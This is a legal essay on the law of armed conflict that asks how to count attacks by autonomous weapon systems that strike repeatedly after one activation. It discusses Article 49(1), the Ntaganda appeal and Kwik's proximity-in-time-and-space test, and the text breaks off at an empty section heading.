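# Commander oversight and legal responsibility for successive engagements by autonomous weapon systems

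## Autonomous weapons and the rules on attack

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some can strike more than once. Suppose a commander sends one to search a valley for enemy armoured vehicles. By noon it has destroyed three, several kilometres apart, and it is still searching. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, required the commander to check the targets and weigh the danger to civilians before attacking. No treaty directly settles whether the commander must do any of this again before the fourth strike, and lawyers disagree.

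Activation is the human act that allows the system to select and engage targets on its own. An engagement is one instance of the system selecting a particular person or object and applying force to it, with one shot or several. The fourth strike in the valley would be the fourth engagement after a single activation. The commander plans or decides upon the attack. The operator runs the system and may be a different person.

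### Which weapons are autonomous

This definition is close to those of the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of armed conflict. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, "without human intervention" means that after activation, sensor readings such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal trigger the use of force. The system compares these readings with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. These weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and some are technically crude.

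A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon system as long as its pilot picks each target and fires. Software that only advises is not one either. The US military's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery for human analysts, and Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references intelligence to suggest targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that a human always makes at least one decision before the output of such a tool has any physical effect.

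Munitions that someone sends at a chosen target are harder to classify, because the same weapon can count as autonomous or not depending on how it is used. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates does not select a target. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, does not select one either when the crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, because its sensor only helps it hit that radar. But Sari notes that a homing weapon begins to fall into the autonomous category if the crew fires it so that it may attack any target of a certain class within a search area.

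The American CBU-105, an air-dropped munition that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small "skeets", each able to find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the Pentagon regards such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the group of vehicles beforehand. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, the family to which the skeets belong, among weapons that are autonomous or have autonomous modes. One release can lead to dozens of engagements, so the question of responsibility for successive strikes arises under either classification.

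Governments have argued over that definition since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, according to Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted a final characterization by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations transcript of that day's discussion, the group's chair explains that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system counts if it chooses for itself within a class of targets, but not if it is sent at a specific group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation". On that reading,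 a CBU-105 dropped on an identified tank column would probably be excluded.

It is unclear how far the consensus goes. Six weeks earlier, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one agreed on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! commentary on the adopted text, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Turkey stated for the record that it regards the characterization as merely descriptive. At the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained about deleted paragraphs and about fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

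### From activation to the next engagement

Existing autonomous weapons "select" targets by finding individual members of a category that people have already fixed, such as a type of armoured vehicle, although the word can suggest that the machine decides for itself whom to fight. In NATO's procedures, as Sari describes them, staff find candidate targets, study them, check that they are lawful and rank them, narrowing the pool at every stage. An autonomous weapon takes over only some steps near the end of this process.

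By the time activation starts the cycle, the people in charge have set the target profile and, usually, the area and time allowed. The system then searches with its sensors and compares any signal it detects with the profile. In a fully autonomous mode, a match also serves as approval, and the system applies force without human confirmation. If it has ammunition and time left, it resumes searching.

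The second search uses the same activation and profile as the first, but refugees may have reached the road since the morning, or the enemy may have abandoned the vehicles. A weapon whose profile consists of shapes and heat signatures will not detect either change unless its designers provided for it.

### Ship guns, loitering munitions and swarms

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input. Against a salvo of missiles it can repeat this sequence in quick succession. An operator supervises and can intervene, but may have little time to do so.

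Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find a target. The Israeli Harpy searches for radars, compares their emissions with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match with no further human confirmation. The attack destroys the Harpy, so a series of engagements requires several of them. The wait between launch and strike makes it legally awkward. The US military met the same problem with LOCAAS, a small weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers that could fly up to 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because, according to CNAS, its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have added cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

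Some weapons wait far longer. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the ocean floor. It ignored surface ships and listened for submarines.

In a swarm, many small munitions share information and coordinate their strikes after launch. One human act might set off dozens of engagements, and what each munition does depends partly on the others. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that people can predict only as probabilities, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could direct such a weapon or limit its effects as the law requires.

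Militaries have mostly been cautious in using autonomous weapons so far. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the systems are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and their effects on civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines.

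The growth in autonomous weapons is in swarms, AI in the targeting process, "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions, and a wider range of targets and settings. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article that defends the lawfulness of many of these weapons, cites the broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. There is less hard evidence about particular strikes. UN experts credited the Turkish-made Kargu-2, reportedly used in Libya in 2020, with a true "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari observes that their account does not establish that the munition carried out the whole target selection process on board.

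The shift matters for the valley example because a fresh legal check between targets might change the decision to fire when the fighting is on land near a town. It would rarely do so when a ship's gun turns from one incoming missile to the next, since each missile is plainly a military target and civilians are seldom nearby.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules govern how commanders may use any weapon, autonomous or not, against a target. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

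The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are defenceless because of wounds. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship meets this test by its nature, but a civilian truck requisitioned by an army meets it only while it is doing military work. The truck's shape does not change when its use does, so a machine that identifies targets by shape will have difficulty telling whether the truck is a military objective. Distinction also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective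 and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

An attack on a military objective may be lawful even if it causes incidental civilian harm, meaning death or injury to civilians or damage to their property. Under the rule of proportionality, commanders must not launch an attack if they expect this harm to be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate. They have to forecast both the harm and the advantage, and no formula converts one into the other. A court would assess the commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers trace this standard to the Hostages Case, a trial of German generals after the Second World War.

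Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to comply with the other two rules. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that puts civilians in less danger. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

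Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, choose means and weigh harm. These are people, usually commanders and their staffs, because a weapon cannot owe a legal duty. The ICRC insists that commanders and combatants stay accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful, although Sari questions whether a human must carry out every part of that assessment.

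Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and only in conflicts between states, with a narrow exception for certain wars of liberation. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties. Customary law fills much of the gap. It grows out of the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC's study of custom lists distinction, proportionality and each of the main precautions as customary rules, and finds that they generally apply in civil wars too. But states do not accept every modern restatement of these rules. Turkey joined the September 2026 consensus on the understanding that phrases with "must" in the text reflect each state's existing obligations, and that accepting them does not concede that they are settled custom.

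### Duties that begin with an attack

The duties to verify the target, choose the means, weigh civilian harm and cancel if circumstances change all apply to "an attack". Article 49(1) of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. The basic rule of distinction in Article 48 and the duty in Article 57(1) to take constant care to spare civilians are broader. They cover military "operations", so they do not depend on where one attack stops and another starts, but they are also much less specific about what a commander has to do.

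Article 49(1) defines "attack" but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. If everything the system does in the valley is one attack, the commander verifies the targets and assesses proportionality once for the whole operation, and after that mainly has to stop it if it becomes unlawful. If each engagement is a separate attack, those duties apply to each of the four, and it is unclear how a commander can meet them for a vehicle that nobody has seen yet.

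How attacks are counted may also affect which rule applies to a mistake. *Bombs, Bots* considers anti-tank weapons used in an area with heavy construction vehicles, some of which the weapons may engage. It treats the danger to these vehicles as a risk that the attacker must minimise and then weigh against the value of destroying enemy armour. The ICRC is stricter about a similar case. It regards activating a system against troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The two may disagree partly because they count attacks differently. If the whole operation is one attack on enemy armour, destroying an excavator looks like incidental harm, but if each engagement is a separate attack, the excavator was the only target of that attack.

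## What counts as one attack

Every strike in the valley fits the definition of an attack in Article 49(1), since the system uses force to destroy an enemy vehicle. But the definition does not mention time, distance, the number of targets or the number of decisions, so a commander cannot tell from it whether destroying three vehicles counts as one attack or three.

### The text and its history

Defining attacks as acts of violence does not settle what counts as one attack, because it is just as unclear what counts as one act. A gunner who fires a burst of twenty rounds has performed one act or twenty, depending on why the acts are being counted.

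The drafting history is not much help either. Ori Pomson, a former legal adviser in the Israeli military, traces it in *Ntaganda Appeals Chamber Judgment Divided on Meaning of "Attack"* (Articles of War, 2021). The ICRC first proposed the concept in draft rules in 1956, and governments hardly reacted. The ICRC later revived the idea for the negotiations that led to Additional Protocol I, and Pomson finds no record of any state objecting to the substance of the definition. The negotiators argued about whether the rules on attacks should apply in every domain of warfare and to acts on a party's own territory, but neither dispute was about where one attack ends.

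The ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Protocol explains "attack" as "combat action", meaning "the use of armed force to carry out a military operation". A lawyer could cite the word "operation" to argue that a series of engagements is one attack, or argue that it is several smaller attacks because force used to carry out an operation is only a part of it. The passage describes the kind of activity that qualifies as an attack, so it would be a mistake to use it to count attacks.

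Article 57 contains better clues. It requires people who plan "an attack", in the singular, to verify "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural. The drafters evidently thought that one attack could have several objectives, and that the attacker had to check all of them. The duty to suspend an attack is another clue, because an attack has to last for a while to be suspended, and a shot cannot be suspended once it is fired. Both clues count against defining an attack as a very small unit, but neither sets an upper limit.

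### The Ntaganda appeal

The closest a court has come to the question is probably the International Criminal Court's case against Bosco Ntaganda, a senior member of a militia in the Ituri region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The militia took the town of Mongbwalu with heavy weapons and then carried out a *ratissage*, a house-to-house sweep in which its members looted, abducted and killed. Their loot included medical equipment from the hospital. In the town of Sayo, some time after the assault, soldiers broke the doors of a church, dug trenches around it and lit a cooking fire inside.

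The prosecutor charged both incidents as the war crime of attacking protected buildings. The trial judges disagreed in 2019, holding that looting a hospital was not an "act of violence against the adversary" and that the damage to the church happened after the actual hostilities. In March 2021 the appeal judges rejected the prosecutor's appeal by four votes to one, but they could not agree on what an attack is. Three of the five thought the trial judges' reading was too narrow, though two of them still voted to reject the appeal.

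*Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2021) defended the narrow reading. The judges noted that the Protocol protects some buildings from "acts of hostility", a broader phrase that also covers demolishing a building already under one's control. Because the drafters of the court's statute chose "attacks" instead, the judges concluded that the drafters meant combat. The only attack that the court's texts define as a series is the one required for crimes against humanity, "a course of conduct involving the multiple commission of acts" against civilians. The judges found no such definition for war crimes, and they took the ordinary meaning from Article 49(1).

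Judge Eboe-Osuji thought that an attack could take place outside the actual fighting, for instance while troops were securing a place they had captured. Judge Ibáñez Carranza, who dissented, looked mainly at consequences, and on her approach pillage or rape could be an attack if it was closely enough linked to the hostilities. While the appeal was pending, Heyns, Casey-Maslen and Probert (2020) made the related argument in *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War) that the rules protecting people in the enemy's hands use a wider notion of attack than the rules on combat. Pomson prefers Morrison and Hofmański's method because they started from the law of armed conflict, while the other two judges started from dictionaries.

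Most of this is about which acts can be attacks, and when, but *Separate opinion of Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa on the Prosecutor's appeal* (Bossa, 2021) also addresses how far a single attack extends. Bossa objected that the trial judges had split the operation into an assault and a sweep "based merely on the weapons used". In her view it was "one planned violent attack against the enemy", and she wrote that Judges Eboe-Osuji and Ibáñez Carranza took the same view of the split. The sweep came immediately after the assault, the militia was still overcoming resistance, and the same plan covered both. Pomson doubts that the trial judges had relied on the weapons. Bossa still voted against the prosecutor. She thought other charges suited the facts better, and in the case of the church the evidence did not show whether the damage happened during the sweep.

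Bossa's opinion offers thin support to a commander who wants to call a long series of autonomous strikes one attack. The three judges who objected to the split did not share one definition of an attack, and Bossa was considering whether the sweep still belonged to the hostilities, not how often anyone had to verify a target. In the same paragraph where she describes one planned attack, she mentions "smaller attacks" that were still going on, so she was using the word at two scales. A broad reading would also have brought more conduct within reach of the criminal law in Mongbwalu, whereas with an autonomous weapon it would leave the commander with fewer checks to make.

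### Barrages and air raids

Armed forces do not usually treat each shell as a separate attack. When a battery fires sixty rounds at an enemy position on a single order, its commander makes one assessment, and most lawyers would call the result one attack. The same goes for an air raid on an airfield with separate aim points for the runway, the hangars and the fuel store. Several states have declared that they judge the military advantage from an attack "as a whole", which implies that an attack can have parts. Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher, concludes in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that very narrow readings of "attack" are inconsistent with how targeting works in practice.

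One attack can therefore include many strikes, but it is harder to say how far the comparison applies to autonomous weapons. In a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, Richard Moyes distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". Commanders do the first with traditional guns, shells and bombs, because a person has decided that the target is at a particular place at a particular time. A weapon triggered by sensors does the second, and the commander does not specify the time and place of the strike. The planners of the airfield raid can check the runway, the hangars and the fuel store before take-off because they know where each of them is. The commander in the valley can check what kind of vehicle the system will look for, but cannot check the fourth vehicle in advance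 without knowing where it will be.

The CBU-105 falls between these cases when a crew drops it on a group of vehicles that somebody has already picked out. Nobody knows in advance which skeet will hit which vehicle, but it seems natural to treat the release as one attack because somebody has looked at the group. If a longer-ranged weapon searched forty kilometres of road for vehicles that nobody had seen, calling the launch one attack would be much harder to justify.

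### Five ways to count

The Asser Institute (2024), an international law centre in The Hague where Kwik works, uses a worked example to ask how many attacks a commander has launched. At 12.00 the commander activates an autonomous weapon system against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At 15.00 the commander uses the same system against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

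Kwik arranges the possible answers on a spectrum from narrow to broad. Adding activation as its broad end gives five candidate units.

| Unit | What counts as one attack | Attacks in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | Each individual shot | 13 |
| Target | All shots at the same target | 8 |
| Small group | A burst of shots at targets that belong together | Depends on what makes a group |
| Signature | All shots at targets that share a characteristic | 1 if the characteristic is "enemy tank", or 2 if each activation starts a new count |
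| Activation | Everything the system does after one activation | 2 |

The commander, the tanks and the damage are the same in every row. Kwik's own test, based on closeness in time and space, gives yet another answer, five attacks.

Counting each target as one attack fits the duty to verify "the objectives to be attacked". It also fits how most people would describe a soldier who needs three rockets to stop one tank. It is less convincing when targets are close together. If four tanks are parked in a row under the same trees, assessing who else is nearby separately for each tank would tell the commander nothing new.

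Counting by small group works for the parked tanks and the CBU-105, but someone has to define a group. The platoon at noon was presumably a group in the military sense, with one leader and one task. The tanks at 15.00 may also have had one leader, but they stood on different roads, each with its own houses and traffic. Whether they form a group depends on whether the definition is based on the enemy's organisation or on the civilians around each tank. For rules meant to protect civilians, the civilians around each tank seem more relevant.

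A signature is the most natural unit from the machine's side, because the system detects whatever matches its target profile. A commander who has satisfied herself that everything with a given radar emission is a hostile air-defence radar has in a sense assessed all of them together. But two things can share a signature and differ in legal status. Article 36 gives the example of a system that responds to the heat of vehicle engines, including civilian ones. Its simplest case is the anti-personnel mine, whose profile might be anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms. If a shared signature were enough, a soldier and a child who stepped on two such mines a month apart would be targets of the same attack. A signature also sets no limits in time or space, so in practice those have to come from the activation or the commander's orders.

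### Counting by shot

Treating each shot as a separate attack is more defensible than it looks. Each shot is plainly an act of violence and can kill someone. Circumstances can also change between shots, as when an infantry soldier stops firing because a civilian has run into view. Requiring a new human judgement before every shot would prevent arguments about groups or signatures and guarantee that a person had considered each use of lethal force.

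Treating each shot as a separate attack would also rule out autonomous weapons altogether, as Kwik points out, because they are designed to fire without a human judgement about each shot. Supporters of a ban would not object to that result, but it would rest on a definition that governments wrote in 1977 for all weapons, and the same reading would apply to many others. A machine-gunner would need a separate legal assessment for each round in a burst. A battery firing sixty shells would be making sixty attacks, each with its own estimate of harm and advantage, although one shell in a barrage may have no military value apart from the rest. No army fights this way, and there is no sign that the states that accepted Article 49(1) thought they were agreeing to do so.

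Defining an attack more narrowly may not always protect civilians better. If a barrage were assessed as sixty separate attacks, the small risk from each might look acceptable even though the risk from the whole barrage did not.

### Counting by activation

The strongest argument for treating every engagement that follows an activation as part of one attack is that the law binds people, and activation is the last thing a person does. A commander who activates a system at noon makes one decision, on one set of information, and the system then carries it out. If it fires at 12.20 while she is in a meeting, it sounds odd to say that she launched an attack at that moment. This approach is also practical, because a log can record who activated the system and when. And when a ship's gun faces a salvo of missiles, treating the whole defence as one attack seems right.

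Counting each activation as one attack becomes a problem when activations last longer, because an activation has no natural end. If a system can stay in the field for a week, a week of strikes counts as one attack, and with a better battery that could become two weeks. Kwik writes that this reading "sanctions extensive autonomous activity", and he rejects both it and counting each shot as an attack.

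This way of counting attacks is also easy to manipulate. If the commander in the Asser example had left the system switched on between 12.00 and 15.00, the same thirteen shots would have hit the same eight tanks, but they would have counted as one attack instead of two. A commander could therefore avoid a second round of checks by leaving the system on.

Writers on these weapons do not usually treat activation as the start of the attack, either. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that with newer systems the user may not know "exactly where and when an attack will take place". If the attack began at activation, the user would always know when it took place. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a SIPRI study with the same title as the ICRC's position paper, describes the user as deciding in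 advance, on assumptions about the circumstances "at the time of the attack". This again puts the attack later than the decision. Neither text was written to settle what counts as one attack, so this is only evidence of usage, but it fits Article 49(1), which defines attacks as acts of violence. If the system searches the valley all afternoon and returns without finding a target, it has been activated, but it is hard to identify an act of violence.

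Supporters of counting each activation as one attack can point to the duty to cancel or suspend it, which lasts as long as the attack does. This duty helps if someone is monitoring the weapon. But it applies only once a problem "becomes apparent", and on the third day of an unsupervised search a problem might not become apparent to anyone.

### Separated targets in a populated area

Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol may seem to supply the missing rule on what counts as one attack. It prohibits as indiscriminate any attack by bombardment that "treats as a single military objective" a number of "clearly separated and distinct" objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the same prohibition appears as Rule 13 in the ICRC's study of customary law.

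This rule was aimed at area bombing, in which air forces treated a whole district as one target because it contained factories or barracks. According to Crimes of War, a reference work on the laws of war, the Nuremberg Tribunal did not examine area bombing in detail, and the practice continued into the Cold War. The book gives the American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong at Christmas 1972 as an example that many believe was illegal on this ground. The 1977 Protocol contained the first explicit ban on area bombing.

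The four tanks at 15.00 were guarding the main routes of a city, so they were very probably separate objectives in a populated area. If the commander had shelled the entire quarter to be sure of hitting all four, she would have broken Article 51(5)(a), even though each tank was a lawful target. The autonomous system fired six shots at four particular tanks and did not shell the streets between them, which remains true even if the six shots are called one attack. The article forbids treating separate objectives as one. Its wording implies that one attack can reach several objectives, so it does not support the claim that each one needs its own attack.

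It also works as a counting rule only for bombardment where civilians are concentrated, so it would not cover the same tanks spread across an empty desert. It gives no distance at which objectives become "clearly separated".

A similar dispute concerns what counts as one *object*. In *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025), Sari considers fighters who use a single flat at the top of a tower block. He argues, against the legal scholar Luigi Daniele, that the whole building is the object because the flat "does not stay up in the air on its own", although civilians inside still count separately in the assessment of proportionality. Even on this broad view, the parts form one object because they physically hold each other up. Tanks on four different roads have no such connection, so Sari's argument does not support treating them as one objective.

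Article 51(5)(a) lends some support, by analogy, to using smaller units of attack in towns. The drafters cared about the space between targets because civilians live there. If a commander makes one general estimate for a whole city and then lets a system search it for anything that matches a tank, she ignores the differences between the places where targets might be. Those differences were the reason for the rule, although she is not bombing the space between the targets. This is a reasonable argument for assessing the four roads separately, but it does not prove that the law already requires treating them as four attacks.

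### "Individual attacks"

The uncertainty about what counts as one attack affects the best-known demand in the debate on autonomous weapons, Article 36's 2013 call for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Campaigners made "meaningful human control" a slogan. Diplomats later adopted the phrase and have spent years arguing about the word "meaningful". They have paid much less attention to "individual attacks", although the demand depends just as much on what those words mean.

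If "individual attack" means a single shot, the demand for human control over individual attacks amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. If it means an engagement of a single target, a person has to exercise some control over each engagement, which is hardly possible when the system is out of radio contact. If it means an activation of the system, a commander who understands her weapon, sets sensible limits and switches it on has arguably met the demand already, whatever the system later strikes. Governments with opposing aims could therefore all agree to the same wording. Kwik finds the same weakness in the common claim that commanders must make legal determinations "per individual attack", and he suspects that vagueness about what counts as one attack has held back both the theory and the diplomacy.

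Article 36's later work partly avoids the problem. In the 2019 paper, Moyes asks for rules on what a target profile may contain, and for users to control the duration and location of each use of a system. A government can check a time limit or a boundary on a map without deciding how many attacks took place inside it. Moyes also concedes that existing law does not give straightforward answers to the questions he raises. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac likewise leave open how far ahead in time, and over how large an area, a commander may make the judgements that the law requires.

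## Grouping engagements by closeness in time and space

In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, a paper from the proceedings of the CyCon 2024 conference on cyber conflict, Jonathan Kwik proposes that several engagements may count as one attack if they happen close enough together in both time and space. This is one scholar's proposal for how to read the treaty, since Article 49(1) mentions neither time nor space. Kwik wants commanders to be able to work out how much a machine may do before they have to start the legal checks again.

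### Kwik's argument

Many of a commander's duties attach to "an attack", so Kwik looks for a definition of one attack that neither forbids autonomous weapons nor leaves them almost unchecked. He rejects counting each shot or each activation as an attack, because he finds both inconsistent with the principles and practice of targeting. Practice seems to count mainly against the single shot. A defender of counting by activation could point to sea mines, which may wait for months after one human act, so the case against that reading has to rest mostly on principle.

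Kwik describes the law of armed conflict as having a "balancing philosophy" between humanitarian and military interests. According to the Asser Institute's summary, humanitarian interests favour a narrow reading of "attack", and military efficiency favours a broad one. A reading that gives everything to one side is therefore probably a bad one, but that still leaves many possible readings between a single shot and a week-long activation. Someone who counted attacks by target could claim to balance these interests just as well.

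So the choice of time and space matters more than the call for a middle position. The best reason for choosing them is that a legal assessment applies to a particular place at a particular moment. When a commander judges that there are no civilians near a group of tanks, her judgement covers a few hundred metres of ground and perhaps the next several minutes. It becomes less reliable as the system moves away and as time passes, but not because of the number of rounds the system fires or a shared radar signature.

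Kwik's book on autonomous weapons, published the same year, takes a similar view of what a commander needs to know. According to Laugrand's (2025) review in a Quebec law journal, *Jonathan Kwik, Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*, the book's key variables for judging a weapon's legality include civilian density, the weather, and the mission's limits on time, space and type of target. One of the book's examples is a system that cannot tell a tram from a tank. A commander can compensate by confining the system to an area without trams. If it strays into the next district, the commander's assessment no longer holds, even though the weapon and its target profile have not changed.

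Laugrand also complains that the book's technical detail pushes the legal analysis into the background, and that the book sometimes skims over the rules themselves. The legal basis for using proximity is uneven. Article 51(5)(a), which refers to "clearly separated and distinct" objectives, gives some support to distance as a measure, at least in towns, but it is harder to find a provision that supports time.

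Kwik's method finds the largest amount of autonomous activity that a commander may lawfully treat as one attack. A commander could apply it by starting with all the shots at one target, then adding the vehicle parked next to it, then the vehicles across the field. She would stop when the next engagement was too far away, or too late, for the same assessment to cover it. The stopping point depends on the context, and would come much sooner in a market town than in an empty desert. Because the result is a maximum, she may still treat every vehicle as a separate attack.

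### How two tank engagements become five attacks

The Asser Institute reports that this method gives five attacks for its example of two activations against eight tanks, and refers readers to the full article for the working. Judging from the facts of the example, the platoon at noon probably counts as one attack, because its four tanks were presumably together and the system engaged them in one episode. The four tanks at 15.00 were guarding different routes through a city, so each probably counts as a separate attack.

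A test of proximity should group tanks that were close together and separate those that were apart. Counting four attacks at noon and one in the afternoon would do the opposite, even though it also makes five. Two attacks at noon and three in the afternoon would also make five if the platoon had divided and two of the guard tanks had shared a junction, but nothing in the example suggests this.

If the derivation is right, it also implies that engagements must be close in both time and space to count as one attack. Even if the system fired all six of its afternoon shots within a minute, that would not have made them one attack, because they were too far apart.

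The result also means that attacks do not correspond one-to-one with activations, since a single activation at 15.00 produced four attacks. A commander therefore could not have reduced the number of attacks by leaving the system switched on between the two engagements. There would still have been five, because the tanks would have been just as far apart.

In the valley, the system destroyed three vehicles several kilometres apart in one morning. Those are probably three attacks, and the next strike would be a fourth.

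### How often the checks fall due

Kwik uses practical scenarios to show how often a commander must verify targets or consider cancelling, and when she may assess several engagements together for proportionality. If these duties apply to each attack, a fixed time period cannot determine how often they arise. A system might operate over an isolated airfield for twenty minutes within a single attack, but begin a new attack after two minutes if it crosses into a village.

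In the tank example, the commander would have to do one round of checks for the platoon and four for the tanks in the city. Those four rounds need not require four pauses or four activations. The commander evidently knew that the tanks were guarding the main routes, and if she also knew where each one stood, she could have examined all four places before 15.00. The number of attacks determines how many assessments she must make, but not when she must make them. Making them early is much harder when nobody knows where the targets are.

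Grouping also spares a commander only some of the work. If she treats the noon engagement as one attack, she can make a single estimate of civilian harm for the platoon and its surroundings, but she must still do everything feasible to verify that each of the four tanks is a military objective. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object the weapon will hit, and he cites the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the defence argued that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this argument and held that civilian and military objects must be distinguished case by case. By the same reasoning, parking a car among tanks does not make it a target.

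Sari goes further and thinks the proportionality rule does not apply at all until someone or something has chosen the actual target. He credits Kwik's book with recognising this problem, though not its full implications. If he is right, a commander cannot solve the problem by treating a series of strikes on unknown vehicles as one attack, because she would have a larger unit to assess and still not know what was in it.

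Kwik also favors strict limits on commanders. Laugrand reports him as arguing that using an autonomous weapon outside the scenarios it was designed for, or without a human operator first validating the targets, should in itself count as an indiscriminate attack. If "targets" means individual vehicles, the search of the valley was unlawful by this standard from the start, regardless of how the strikes are grouped. If it means types of vehicle, the search may have been lawful, and the grouping still matters.

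### A fast swarm over a wide area

Suppose a swarm of thirty munitions spreads over an area ten kilometres across and hits vehicles in five villages within ninety seconds. If distance made the strikes on the tanks in the city separate attacks, it must do the same for the villages, so this is at least five attacks. Nobody can carry out a fresh check between them, so the commander has to make all five assessments before release. The swarm's speed helps her here, because information from just before the launch will be nearly as fresh for the last village as for the first.

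This assumes that the commander knows which villages the swarm will strike. Sari describes a hypothetical system, based on the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb, that searches an area for several types of target, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them. A commander using such a swarm could count the attacks only afterwards.

To apply Kwik's test in advance, a commander would have to limit the area and period so tightly that any engagements within them would be close enough to count as one attack. These limits are workable for a single munition, or for a few searching the same field, but they would remove most of the value of a swarm meant to cover ten kilometres at once.

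The idea of closeness is also incomplete when applied to a swarm. About forty vehicles might be spread along ten kilometres of road, one every 250 metres. Each is close to its neighbours, and there is no obvious place to divide the line, but its two ends may be in different towns. If being close to a neighbour is enough to put a vehicle in the same attack, the whole column is one attack, however long it is. The better reading is that everything in an attack must be reasonably close to everything else in it, which fits the idea of a maximum extent. But someone then has to divide the line, and some vehicles only 250 metres apart will fall into different attacks.

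### Two strikes on one convoy, six hours apart

In a hypothetical case, an autonomous weapon system destroys the lead truck of a military convoy at 09.00, and the other trucks stop. At 15.00 it destroys another truck a hundred metres away. The system would have to be either a drone with two missiles or two munitions with more endurance than a Harpy. According to a Brookings article that Sari cites, a Harpy strikes only once and can search for only about two and a half hours.

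The two strikes are very close in space, and their target would ordinarily be considered the same convoy. But in the six hours between them, the drivers could have abandoned their vehicles, medics could have reached the wounded, or people from a nearby village could have come to look for salvage. The commander's estimate from before 09.00 provides little information about any of this. Under Kwik's approach, the strikes should count as two attacks, with new checks before the second.

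It is less clear that the passing of time itself makes the difference. An operator who had watched the convoy on live video all day and seen nobody approach would have better information at 15.00 than a commander whose weapon had been out of contact for ten minutes in a busy street. In the military procedures that Sari describes for fleeting targets, forces track a target continuously to be sure it is still the one they identified. Norway's military manual similarly requires forces to identify a person again if they lose sight of that person. Both suggest that a break in observation matters more than how much time has passed.

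Kwik could reply that elapsed time is a good proxy for stale information when nobody is watching, and that autonomous weapons are most useful in those conditions. He could also treat observation as part of the context, so that the permissible gap grows if someone has been watching. This would preserve his result but make time a much less independent measure than it first seemed. The weapon's own tracking would not be enough, because it might confirm that the truck is the same one without detecting the medics beside it.

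Daniele Amoroso, another legal scholar whom Sari cites, argues that commanders can settle proportionality at the planning stage only for deliberate missions by weapons that do not loiter. During a six-hour wait between strikes, for example, the expected civilian harm or military advantage could change.

### A defensive gun and a stream of missiles

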